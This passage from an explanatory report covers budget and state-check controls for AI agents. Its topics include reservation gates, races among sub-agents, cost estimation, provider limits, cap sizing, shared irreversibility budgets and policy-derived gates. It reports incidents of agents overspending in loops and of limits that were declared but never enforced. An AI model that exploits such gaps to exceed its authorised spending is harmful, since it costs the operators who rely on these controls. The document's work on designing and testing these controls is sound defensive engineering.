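To build the catalogue, Khan took popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and kept those that either offered a cost or token limit or had a complaint about runaway spending. Khan then searched their public issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates found. Of these, 63 were users' reports of real overruns, and most of the rest were feature requests or gaps that maintainers had acknowledged. Because Khan looked where trouble was likely and kept the entries that showed it, the catalogue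 can't give the share of users or runs that overspend, and Khan doesn't claim that it can. In a second sample of 20 projects, chosen by popularity alone, 12 projects had at least one qualifying report.

Even the count of 63 is somewhat uncertain. Two people independently labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request, and they agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the 63 comes from a different grouping, which that score doesn't cover.

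### Alerts and late checks

An alert notifies a person that spending has passed some level, but that person has to stop it. The overspend is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay before someone acts. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud billing data runs about a day behind what agents spend. The DN42 agent was spending about $270 an hour, and an alert based on day-old data would have arrived at about the time the operator shut it down. The ledger agent's entire loss occurred within an hour, before such an alert would have arrived.

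Software near the agent can do better by adding up the cost of each call as it finishes and refusing further calls once the total passes the cap. If the agent makes one call at a time, it can overspend by at most the cost of one call. That may be acceptable when each model call costs a few cents, but the software can't stop a single $5,000 payment from exceeding the cap, because it counts the payment only after the money has gone.

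Khan tested five existing controls, each with a two-cent cap, on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly. Two tracked dollars after each call, and the other three counted steps or turns, which developers sometimes use as a stand-in for money. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs. In a further test with a cap of about half a cent, a step counter let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the cap, because a step limit doesn't account for what each step costs. Khan had turned off the model's randomness for the main comparison, so the 30 identical results are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent trials, though the same result follows from arithmetic.

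### Reserve, confirm and release

A gate can stop a call that would exceed the cap only if it reserves money before the call runs. Let *B* be the cap, *S* the actual cost of all finished calls, and *Q* the total reserved for calls still running.

1. Estimate *e*, the most that the next call could cost.
2. Compare *S* + *Q* + *e* with *B*. If the sum is greater, refuse the call. Otherwise add *e* to *Q*. The comparison and the addition have to be atomic, meaning that no other agent can read or change the figures between them.
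3. Run the call.
4. Read the actual cost, *c*. In another atomic step, subtract *e* from *Q* and add *c* to *S*, which releases whatever the call didn't use.
5. If the call fails, or no cost comes back, count the whole of *e* as spent until the provider's bill shows otherwise.

The method keeps *S* + *Q* at or below *B*. Step 2 rejects any call that would push the sum above *B*, and step 4 changes the sum by *c* − *e*, which is zero or negative as long as the call cost no more than its estimate. Actual spending therefore never exceeds the cap if every estimate is high enough. Khan proves essentially this result and describes the proof as bookkeeping. Khan also notes that computer clusters and networks have long reserved capacity in the same way, though they usually know beforehand how much a job will use.

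Suppose the cap is $10, an agent has spent $8.60, and ten sub-agents are each about to make a call that costs $0.90. If each sub-agent separately checks the recorded $8.60, it calculates that its own call would bring the total to $9.50 and goes ahead. Together, the ten calls bring the total to $17.60. Every check ran before the money was spent and read the recorded total correctly, but the checks failed because none of them included the other nine calls.

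If each sub-agent must reserve money before its call, the first sets aside $0.90 and the committed total becomes $9.50. A second reservation would raise the total to $10.40, so the gate refuses that call and the remaining eight, and spending ends at $9.50.

Programmers call this fault a race because the result depends on which operation finishes first. Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents that shared a cap of $0.0006 and made calls costing $0.00023 each. Without a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time use the shared total, all three passed the check before any had recorded a cost, and they exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. With a lock and a reservation, they exceeded it in none of 30 runs. The model's randomness was again off, so these figures demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often real systems fail.

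When Khan varied the cap, the unlocked version overshot only if the three calls together cost more than the cap. The fault can therefore stay hidden for months and appear only when the budget is nearly gone, which is when the limit is needed. Eleven of the 110 entries in the catalogue involve this kind of delegation to sub-agents.

Another way to avoid the race is to give each sub-agent its own share of the budget, so there is no shared total to update. This tends to leave usable money unspent. When Khan split the $0.0006 three ways, each share was smaller than the estimate for one call, and the gate blocked all three calls although the full amount would have covered two. In the $10 example, each of the ten sub-agents would get $0.14 and none could make its call.

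Khan's own tool relies on the Rust compiler to reject any program that copies a budget, spends it twice, or uses it after handing it to a sub-agent. A correctly locked counter in Python, a more common language for agents, also kept to the cap, and for a single agent a four-line counter was enough. The advantage of Rust is that the compiler catches a forgotten lock. None of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue is written in Rust, so most teams will have to write the lock and test it. A useful test launches many calls at once when the budget is nearly exhausted.

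### Estimating the cost

The cap holds only if estimates are high enough, but high estimates cause false blocks. Suppose $1.40 remains and the next call would cost $0.90, as expected. A gate that reserves twice the expected cost needs $1.80, so it blocks the call, even though the call would have left $0.50 unspent.

Some actions use up a known amount of the budget. A payment uses the amount paid, and a budget gate that counts deleted records can often get the exact number beforehand. The gate can then reserve the exact amount, so the estimate itself causes no false blocks. The cost of a model call is harder to estimate, because the provider charges for the tokens it receives and the tokens it generates, and the length of the reply is unknown until the model has finished. A safe estimate assumes the longest reply that the request permits.

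The gate also has to count the input tokens, and providers divide text into tokens differently. Khan's simplest method counts each byte of the request as one token, which is safe because a token normally covers at least one byte. English text averages about four bytes per token, so the method can overestimate heavily. If input tokens cost $3 per million and output tokens cost $15 per million, then for an 8,000-byte request with a maximum reply of 1,000 tokens, the gate reserves $0.024 for the input and $0.015 for the reply, or $0.039 in total. If the request is actually 2,000 tokens and the reply is 200, the call costs $0.009, less than a quarter of the reservation.

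*Token Budgets* gives inconsistent figures for how much this method reserves in practice. Its abstract gives four to six times the actual cost. The main results, based on 5,190 calls, give a mean of 6.20 times and a median of 2.51, but a later passage calls 6.2 the median. The main results are the most credible because they come with a sample size and the two figures appear together more than once. The later passage probably mislabels the mean. On these figures, a typical call reserved about two and a half times its cost, and the mean is much higher because a minority reserved many times more.

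In Khan's trial on real work with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, the agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. The gate let 22 tasks run and refused 18, and spending stopped at 4.04 cents. The gate was reserving an average of 5.64 times the actual cost, or roughly one cent per task, which was more than the 0.96 cents left. The completed tasks cost about 0.18 cents each, so the remaining money would have paid for about five more. By this estimate, about 5 of the 18 refusals were false blocks. The race experiment also had false blocks, since the locked version refused two of the three calls in each run, although $0.0006 would have covered two calls at their real cost.

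These results seem to conflict with another of Khan's findings, that 160 live runs with varying amounts of randomness produced no overspending and no false refusals. Both can be true if few of the 160 runs came close to their cap, or if a refusal counts as correct whenever the estimated cost, not the real cost, didn't fit under the cap. The 160 runs are good evidence that the cap held but much weaker evidence that the gate rarely stops legitimate calls. Comparing how often different gates stop legitimate calls needs evidence from more than one system.

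Better estimates reduce the problem. A version that adjusts its estimates from earlier calls cut the median reservation to 2.11 times the actual cost. Using the provider's token count cut it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. A gate could use the quick estimate by default and request the exact count only when the quick estimate would lead to a refusal. The agent would then wait only when it was close to the cap, where a second's delay does much less harm than a false block.

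### When the estimate is too low

Overestimates waste part of the budget, while underestimates let spending exceed the cap. Khan identifies reasoning models as the main danger. These models generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and providers charge for it without returning it. Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible reply and warns that the request's output limit doesn't bound it, so an estimate based on that limit can be far too low. The estimate is sound if a provider's output limit does include the hidden tokens, so developers need to check this for each model they use.

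Providers also offer settings that limit reasoning directly. Khan recommends those as the main control, with the reservation method added to limit the total over many calls. The reservation is easy to miscalculate, and the paper's own example is off by a factor of ten. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million comes to about 1.5 cents, while the paper's reservation, converted at its stated unit, is about 15 cents. Reserving too much only causes false blocks, but reserving too little by the same factor would let an agent spend ten times the intended amount.

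The cost reported after a call can also be wrong. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the real cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, by 13.9% on average across the sessions. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by an average of 137.9%. The gate cannot detect the overspend because its own total stays below the cap. In a matching simulation with a fifth of the cost reported, correcting the total against the real bill after every three calls cut the average overspend to 22.9%. Real billing data may arrive too late for such frequent corrections, but a daily comparison would still show that the gate's figures were wrong.

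Prices can change during a job too. The Codex agent moved to a different model partway through, and a gate that kept using the old model's price would have reserved the wrong amount for every later call. The gate should look up the price of the model that will run the call, and block calls to any model it has no price for.

Cloud resources need a different estimate, because creating a server costs almost nothing but running it costs money every hour. If the gate released the reservation as soon as the server existed, an agent could create hundreds of servers within a small budget. The gate has to reserve the hourly price multiplied by the time the server may run, and hold that amount until someone deletes the server. This estimate is an upper bound only if something deletes the server when its time is up. If such a gate had controlled the DN42 agent's AWS deployments, each duplicate set of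 servers would have needed its own reservation, and the deployments would have stopped once the whole budget was reserved.

### Working out the worst case before a run

A reservation gate can stop an agent halfway through a job, and the money already spent may then be wasted. It helps to know the largest possible cost before starting. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, derive a limit on the number of attempts for a harness that divides a job into steps. Each step has a maximum number of attempts, and a separate check that the agent can't edit decides whether the step is complete. If a later step fails, the harness can send the work back to an earlier one and restore the attempts of every step it repeats. This is a repair round. If step *v* allows *m*ᵥ attempts and the whole job allows *R* repair rounds, then

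total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ

Suppose a job has three steps that allow 10, 10 and 5 attempts, and permits two repair rounds after the first run. It can make at most 3 × (10 + 10 + 5) = 75 attempts. All of these numbers are in the job's configuration file, so the operator can work out the limit before running the job.

The limit on repair rounds has to cover the whole job. If each step had its own allowance, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever while both still appeared to have rounds left. The count also has to survive a crash, so the harness reads it from a permanent log. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed that rule and ran the relevant test, the test never finished. A spending limit needs a permanent log too, because a gate that keeps its totals only in memory gives the agent a fresh budget after every restart.

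The formula limits the number of attempts, but one attempt can contain many model calls, so the operator also has to cap the cost of each attempt to limit spending. If each of the 75 attempts can cost at most $0.40, the whole job can cost at most $30. The real cost will usually be much lower, because the formula assumes that every step uses all its attempts in every round. The figure is therefore more useful for deciding whether to approve a job than for predicting its bill.

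The harness can also limit total tokens and elapsed time, and it can stop a job after a set number of consecutive attempts that change nothing. This last rule can stop a stuck agent long before a dollar cap would. In tests with a scripted worker, it stopped a completely stalled job after three attempts, when the attempt limit would have allowed ten. Retry loops are the largest group in the *Token Budgets* catalogue, at 27 of the 110 entries, though the two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

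### A limit that nothing enforced

After proving their results, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that one of their own limits did not work. All 69 job configurations in their catalogue declared a maximum running time. The software validated the number, displayed it before the run and recorded it afterwards, but compared it with the clock only between attempts. A job with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated 300-second default elsewhere in the software stopped it. Checking a budget after each call has the same fault.

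Fixing the limit revealed that its values were wrong. In 65 of the 69 configurations, a job had 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per turn, so most jobs would have run out of time within a turn or two. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration worker finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds. Unreasonable values go unnoticed while a limit is not enforced, so a team that turns on enforcement should expect a burst of false blocks until it corrects them.

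The repaired version also reserves part of the declared time limit for the agent to write a handover note when it has to stop. A spending limit can likewise hold back a small amount so that the agent can leave its work in a usable state. The harness still never interrupts a completion check, because half a check gives no answer, and by default it allows the check as much time as the whole job, so a job can run for up to twice its declared time.

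For every limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. When they removed the code that enforced the time limit, a job with a two-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds and the test failed, as it should. Checking that the limit appeared on the settings page would not have revealed the fault in the original time limit. To test a budget gate the same way, one sets a cap below the cost of one call, attempts the call, and confirms that no request reached the provider.

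### Which provider limits stop spending

Khan recommends a provider limit as the outer barrier, with reservations closer to the agent. The limit's behavior at the threshold is critical, because a page headed "budget" may offer anything from blocking further spending to sending an email alert.

| Provider control | What Khan reports | Does it stop usage? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the output of one call | The provider enforces it on its own servers | Yes, for that call only |
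| AWS Budgets with budget actions | AWS revokes access to the service when spending passes a threshold | Yes, but only after the threshold |
| OpenAI organisation limits and Anthropic workspace limits | Spending limits that the user's own code can't bypass | Presented as a stop, with no detail of how calls end |
| Google Cloud billing budgets and Azure Cost Management | Comparable quotas for a whole account | Not established |

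Limits on a single call take effect immediately but, like DX Terminal Pro's trade-size limit, don't restrict the number of calls. A $5 cap per call would probably have allowed most of the ledger agent's calls.

AWS's budget actions can stop an agent, but perhaps not in time. If they depend on the billing data that Wiggers describes as running about a day late, an agent could keep spending for most of a day after passing the threshold. This would be a hard limit in the sense that the agent can't override it, but it would not have helped in the ledger agent's case. A budget that only sends a notification depends on the same data and on someone reading the message.

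Khan's list does not show which of the remaining account limits currently refuse calls and which only notify. Until a team has seen a provider refuse a call for exceeding the limit, it should treat that provider's budget as an alert. To test it, the team can set a one-dollar limit on a test account, make small calls until it has passed the limit, and record whether calls start to fail, how long that takes and how much it has spent by then. It should repeat the test with several calls running at once, for the same reason it tests its own gate that way.

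Prepaid accounts are another option. Khan describes a payment service, ATXP, that gives an agent a wallet and refuses its requests once the wallet is empty. This limits the loss without anyone monitoring the bill, but a request already in progress can still cost more than the balance.

Even when it works perfectly, a provider limit usually covers a whole account or workspace, so one runaway agent can use up the allowance and cut off every other agent that shares it. The limit also covers only one company's charges, while an agent may be paying one provider for a model and another for servers. Capping their combined cost requires a gate near the agent.

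## Choosing the size of the limit

A lower limit reduces the maximum cost of a mistake, but it also stops more legitimate work. To choose a limit, a team has to measure how much legitimate work costs and how much that cost varies, then decide how much it could afford to lose.

### Per-run and daily caps

Suppose a company's agents make 400 runs a day, where a run is one job from the user's request to the agent's last action. The median run costs $4, but a few cost many times more. A log-normal distribution often describes costs like these reasonably well. In this distribution the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, and a parameter σ, here 0.8, sets the spread. For a median *m*, the cost at a given percentile is

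cost = *m* × e^(*z*σ)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations at which a bell curve reaches that percentile. For the 99th percentile, *z* is 2.326, so the cost is 4 × e^1.861, or about $25.70. A per-run cap at that level stops 1% of legitimate runs, which is about four a day.

| Percentile | Cap per run | Legitimate runs stopped per day | Money spent on those runs | Most that 400 runs can cost |
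|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | $11.20 | 40 | $450 | $4,500 |
| 95th | $14.90 | 20 | $300 | $6,000 |
| 99th | $25.70 | 4 | $100 | $10,300 |
| 99.9th | $47.40 | 0.4 | $20 | $19,000 |

The cap loses money on an ordinary day. If it is set at the 99th percentile, the four runs it stops have already cost about $100 and may have produced nothing, while finishing them would have cost only about $37 more. The cap saves money when a run goes wrong. It would have stopped the accounting agent, which spent $50,000 at a little over $3 a call, after about seven calls.

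The last column shows that a per-run cap only weakly limits daily spending. If all 400 runs reached $25.70, the company would pay about $10,300 without any run exceeding the cap. A normal day costs about $2,200, because the average run costs $5.51 (a few expensive runs pull the average above the median). The standard deviation of a single run is about $5.20. If the runs are independent, expensive and cheap ones partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the daily total is only $5.20 × √400, or about $104.

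A daily cap of $2,600 is therefore almost four standard deviations above normal. Ordinary spending would reach it on fewer than one day in a thousand, and the cap cuts the worst case to a quarter of what the per-run cap allows. The company still needs the per-run cap, because without it one stuck run could spend the whole $2,600 and cut off every other run that day. A per-action cap gives similar protection within a run, for example by blocking a $20 purchase in a job whose calls normally cost a few cents.

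The daily cap must also leave room for money the gate has reserved but might not spend. If the gate reserves the full $25.70 whenever a run starts, 30 simultaneous runs tie up about $770, and late on an ordinary day the gate will refuse runs the company could afford. Reserving money call by call ties up much less, although Khan's tool, with its default estimates, would still reserve $3,000 over a day to cover $500 of spending.

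### When runs are not independent

The $104 figure is only as good as the assumption of independence. If *s* is the standard deviation of one run, *n* is the number of runs and every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

*s* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

With a correlation of 0.01, the daily figure rises from $104 to about $233, and normal spending would hit the $2,600 cap on roughly one day in twenty. With a correlation of 0.05, it rises to about $477, and the cap would stop work on roughly one day in five. Correlations this small are too weak to notice by comparing individual runs, but they do show up in daily totals. It is therefore safer to base a daily cap on several months of recorded totals than to multiply up the cost of one run.

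Past spending totals don't show how much spending could rise if a new fault affects many users at once. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) describe such a fault in LiteLLM, software that companies place between their agents and model providers, often to track spending. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, a discount called prompt caching. Between 4 and 10 July 2026, a bug in two versions of LiteLLM broke that discount for Claude Code sessions that used one of Amazon's interfaces. Affected customers reported that their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled for the same work. Every request still returned a correct answer, so the fault was visible only in the cache statistics and the bill.

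In the worked example, a fault like this would raise the median run to between $8 and $12. The per-run cap would then stop between 7% and 17% of runs, and the daily cap would run out after roughly 160 to 240 of the 400 runs. It is debatable whether these are false blocks. The users wanted the work done and their requests were sound, but the company was unknowingly overpaying for every run, and a cap would have exposed the fault on the first day. A soft limit at $2,600 would also expose it, without stopping work, if somebody reads the warning. The hard limit could then be higher, at the most the company is willing to lose in a day.

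Changing the model also changes the cost of every run. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 splits the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous model, although total token usage improved in the company's own coding tests. A team can't tell in advance whether its own costs will rise or fall, so it should measure them again after changing models.

### What real runs cost

The worked example uses one median and one spread for all of a company's work. Real work includes different kinds of job, and capping each kind separately allows much tighter limits. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) had the model Kimi K3 fix five real software bugs, varying how fully the request described each bug and the model's reasoning effort. Each combination ran 15 times, for 2,700 runs in total. The cost of repeating the same combination typically varied by a factor of 1.34,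 which corresponds to a σ of about 0.29. With that spread, the 99th percentile is only twice the median, compared with 6.4 times in the worked example.

Most jobs are probably less predictable than fixing these five bugs, since the agent solved four of them in at least 98% of runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 bugs. The most expensive of the four runs usually cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but some pairs of runs on the same bug differed in cost by a factor of 30.

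Small changes in how people use an agent can make a cap too low. In Smékal's experiment, raising the thinking effort from low to maximum increased the typical cost from about 12 cents to 56 cents. A cap that stopped 1% of runs at low effort would stop most runs at maximum effort. Cutting the request to a short description of the problem raised costs by about 30% on average and by 115% for one bug.

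A cheap trial run makes the cost of a new kind of job much easier to predict. When Smékal predicted the cost of the fifth bug from the other four, the typical error was 161%. A single 11-cent trial on the fifth bug reduced the error to 36%. Even then, the prediction had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the real cost of 90% of the combinations, and by 1.7 after ten trials. These were average costs for each combination, so a cap on individual runs needs a larger margin. Asking the agent for an estimate is less reliable. The models that Bai and colleagues tested consistently underestimated their own use, and their predictions correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best.

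Teams often choose a round number, and its effect depends heavily on the work. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports what OpenAI's Codex cost to run on 80 command-line tasks and 300 bug fixes. A $5 cap would have stopped one or two of the command-line tasks (up to 2.5%), depending on the thinking effort, and none of the bug fixes. The most expensive command-line task cost $12.66, while no bug fix cost more than $4.16.

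The number of stopped runs doesn't measure how much useful work the company loses. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each bug by cost and found that success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often repeated views and edits of the same files. The company may therefore lose little by stopping a run that has become unusually expensive and starting again, at least when the work can safely be repeated.

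Some stopped runs are worth much more. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of records to process with a budget of five million tokens, too few to send each record to the model. The agents had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small program. The budget stopped 21 of the 60 runs, and eight of those had not produced the required file. All of the agents could check their remaining budget, so this ability does not ensure that an agent finishes in time.

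Sonthalia and colleagues repeated those 21 runs without enforcing the budget. The overall results hardly improved, with 47 of the 60 runs scoring below the same model when it answered records directly, compared with 48 before. But Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each average covers only two runs, so some of that gain may be luck, but it is large enough that a team should check which runs its cap is stopping before treating them all as equally dispensable.

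Published averages can provide a starting point, but they go out of date quickly. In 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, with 90% of users below $12. The current version gives about $13 per active day, with 90% of users below $30, so a $12 daily cap based on the old figures would now be below the average. Because the 90% is a share of users, not of work, a $30 cap would mostly stop the same heavy users repeatedly, and they may be doing the company's most demanding jobs. Anthropic recommends a small pilot to find a baseline. On its business plans, an administrator can set different limits for the organisation, a group or one person.

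### Capping panic orders in the Beer Game

A budget gate can also limit what agents buy. In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, four players form a supply chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers want, and deliveries take about two weeks. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week, and owing a customer a case costs $1 a week.

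Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the players with AI agents. They then gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked orders that exceeded it. The supply chain's total costs fell with every model.

| Model | Cost without a budget | Cost with a budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | −25% |
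| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | −39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 | −41% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $708 | −3% |

These are averages for a 20-week game, in which student teams averaged $3,207. The paper's appendix labels the last model Qwen2.5 3B, so there is some doubt about which Qwen model produced that row.

The cap helps because one bad order causes others. A retailer that runs out of beer tends to order far too much, partly because it overlooks the cases already on their way. The wholesaler sees only the large order, mistakes it for real demand and orders even more from the distributor, and the same thing happens at the factory. When all this beer arrives, the shortage is over and everyone pays to store the surplus. Cutting the first panic order prevents both the surplus it would have created and the false impression of demand it would have given suppliers.

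Qwen probably gained so little because it places fewer panic orders than more erratic models do, so the budget has less to cut. Its average also understates the benefit. In a 25-week game, the budget reduced Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost in 30 runs by 45%. Small differences in early orders grow over the weeks, so a cap can prevent more excess cost in a longer game. A company that runs a short trial and looks only at average cost could drop a limit that it would later need.

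In the 25-week experiment, each agent could spend up to twice the total customer demand. Customers in the standard game want 184 cases over that time, so an agent could order up to 368 if spending is counted in cases. Long and colleagues could choose this figure because they knew the demand beforehand, but a real company would not know it. They warn that an overly tight cap can prevent a proper response to a real change in demand. They report results for only one cap size in this experiment, so it is unclear how much tighter the cap could be before costs rose again.

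The results also don't show whether the cap blocked orders that the agents needed. They don't include a count of blocked orders or separate panic orders from sensible ones, so the false-block rate is unknown. The total cost includes the $1 penalty for beer owed to customers, so any harm from blocked orders was smaller than the savings on average. The prompt has a place for budget information, so some of the savings may also have come from agents knowing about the budget and ordering more cautiously before the gate had anything to block.

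### A shared budget for losses that remain

Separate budgets work badly when many agents react to the same event. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line and allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of residual loss in a trading day. On a calm day, the agents place about 25 orders in total and stay within that tolerance. When a supplier's price rise makes buying immediately look sensible to all of them, they propose about 125 more orders within a twentieth of the day.

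Each of those orders passed its own agent's limits, but together they exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With ten agents, individual limits were enough to keep the loss within tolerance. The loss was 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with a thousand, because each new agent added its own allowance while the company's tolerance stayed the same.

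Dividing the tolerance equally would not work well either, because each agent would get only $5,000, too little for a typical order, even on days when the other 49 agents were buying nothing. Mohammadi instead gives the company one shared budget and deducts each action's likely residual loss from it. A draft order that anyone can cancel then uses almost none of the budget, while a signed long-term contract uses a lot of it.

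The charge is deliberately cautious. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average and loses the other 25%. Because recovery varies, the charge equals the 95th percentile of the loss, which is 52% of the order's value. A typical $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget.

Before an order goes through, the gate applies the same test as a spending reservation to three budgets: the agent's, its workflow's and the company's. If all three have room, it reserves the charge in all of them in one step. Otherwise, it refuses the order. The price comes from a trusted service outside the agent, and an action the service doesn't recognise is charged at the highest rate that might apply. A user who wrongly believes a purchase is refundable can't lower the charge by telling the agent so.

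When the company's budget was set equal to its tolerance, the simulated losses never exceeded the tolerance, however many agents there were, and averaged 48% of it. The average was low because the gate adds up bad outcomes for each order, but independent orders rarely all turn out badly together. This also explains the gap between $10,300 and $2,200 in the first example.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already proposed an irreversibility budget for military agents. It gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent has to pause until a person authorises it to continue. In an invented example, eight surveillance drones have 5 points each but only 25 between them, so they can't all use their full allowances. Because the agent pauses only after the total reaches the limit, the last action can take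 the total over it. Mohammadi's gate instead checks before each action and bases the charge on the expected loss.

### What the shared budget costs

The shared budget protects the company mainly by refusing orders during the burst. When the budget equals the tolerance, all the routine orders before the burst pass, but only 14% of the orders in the burst do. The budget is then spent, so ordinary purchases stop until it is renewed.

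It is hard to tell how many of the refused orders were false blocks. Each was within its agent's authority and made sense for its product line. Whether the company wanted all of them together depends on whether it based its $250,000 tolerance on careful thought about the risk or chose the number with little thought. If prices were about to rise sharply, a company with a poorly chosen tolerance could lose more from the refusals than it would have lost from the orders.

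Halving the budget still lets 93% of routine traffic through. This figure presumably covers only the time before the burst, since a full day of routine orders uses about 85% of the original budget. Doubling the budget lets more of the burst through, but losses then exceed the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. The risk grows noticeably only when the budget exceeds 1.5 times the tolerance, so in this simulation the company could have raised its budget by half with little added risk. That depends on losses staying independent, though, which is hard to count on during a burst.

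Re-authorisation restores most of the work that stops after the burst. An approver can let through up to 50 further actions, each charged to a separate account for exceptions, so the ordinary limit doesn't change. This brings the share of later work that goes ahead back up to 93% and adds $75,000 of approved exposure. A calm day has only about 25 orders, so the allowance is generous, and the company is close to having someone approve each purchase by hand. Mohammadi doesn't count approved exposure as an overshoot, so the simulation can't show whether the approver made good decisions.

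A limit for each workflow helps prevent one workflow from using up the shared budget and leaving nothing for the others. When Mohammadi simulated a rogue workflow, a normal one completed only 48% of its work. Capping each workflow at 60% of the shared budget raised that to 89%.

All of these results depend on the charges being right. When charges were half of what they should have been, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, although the gate's records showed nothing wrong. When charges were four times too high, the gate let through only 5% of the value that the agents proposed to buy. That would be very costly for the business, but people would notice and complain. It is therefore safer to start with charges somewhat too high and lower them as evidence about real losses comes in.

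The more worrying failure happens when an event increases both the number of orders and the loss on each, as when a supplier stops giving refunds just when everyone wants to cancel. Mohammadi simulated this by cutting average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%. The average order then lost 75% of its value, but the gate still charged 52%, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges after the burst began helped only if it happened almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the burst, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and with twice that delay, raising the charges made no difference.

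Some evidence from outside the simulation suggests that agents act alike. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that the task largely determined which outside actions the agents took, whichever agent was doing it. These were test tasks, so the results don't show how often purchasing agents would all buy at once, or how much of the money a company would get back.

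No company has reported using this budget. Mohammadi chose the distribution of losses in the simulation and could calculate the correct charge from it. A real company would have to estimate that distribution from its own refunds and write-offs, and it may have very few records from the kind of day when the limit matters most.

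## Writing a state check

A state check can distinguish a useful order from an accidental duplicate, which a budget gate can't do because both orders cost the same. This works only if somebody has written down what must be true before an order goes out and the check can look it up. Most of the work is turning a sentence that people understand into a test that a program can run. A small mistake in the test can make the check useless or cause it to block nearly all legitimate work.

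### From a sentence to a test

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function:

*g*(tool, arguments, state) → allow or reject

The function reads the proposed call and the affected database, changes nothing, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, take an airline's rule, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and turn it into such a function. Someone doing this by hand would have to settle four things:

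1. which tools the rule covers (here, the one that changes the flights in a reservation)
2. which argument identifies the record (the reservation number)
3. which fact to read from the record (the cabin class)
4. what to do for each value of that fact, including when it is missing

The finished test rejects a flight change if the reservation is in basic economy. Even this simple test blocked more than the sentence forbids. That can happen when one tool makes several kinds of change, because a test attached to the tool applies to all of them.

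A state check needs a deliberate rule for missing values. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks a call while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until some condition holds. If the cabin field is empty, the prohibition "the cabin must not be basic economy" allows a change, while the precondition "the cabin must be economy or business" blocks it. The precondition is safer for irreversible actions, but any missing data can then block a valid call.

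*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) writes a tool's conditions as {*P*} *t* {*Q*}, a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about programs. Tool *t* may run only if the precondition *P* holds, and the system accepts the result only if the postcondition *Q* holds. The postcondition is useful for state checks too, because a later check could otherwise rely on a malformed look-up result.

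A language model can draft these tests from a policy document, but the drafts need checking. Yu and colleagues tried this on τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Faults would have stopped 29 of the 79 airline drafts and 7 of the 53 shop drafts from working properly. Under the shop's policy, the agent must authenticate the customer before doing anything else. One draft blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the only two tools that could authenticate anyone, so no conversation could have started. Another draft required the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status. Ordinary code caught these faults by comparing each draft with the list of tools and their arguments.

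That comparison can't detect a test that works but enforces the wrong rule. The telecoms policy says to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The draft test reversed this and prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the test over recorded runs in which the agent had succeeded without a gate. The test would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. The same test was correct when attached to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. An author therefore has to check each pairing of test and tool.

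A team without recordings can write its own cases. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model drafted 16 rules for the same airline, and they gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written cases. Each test needs at least one call it should stop and one it should allow. The cases should also run all the tests together, because two individually sound tests can deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

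### Which rules code can decide
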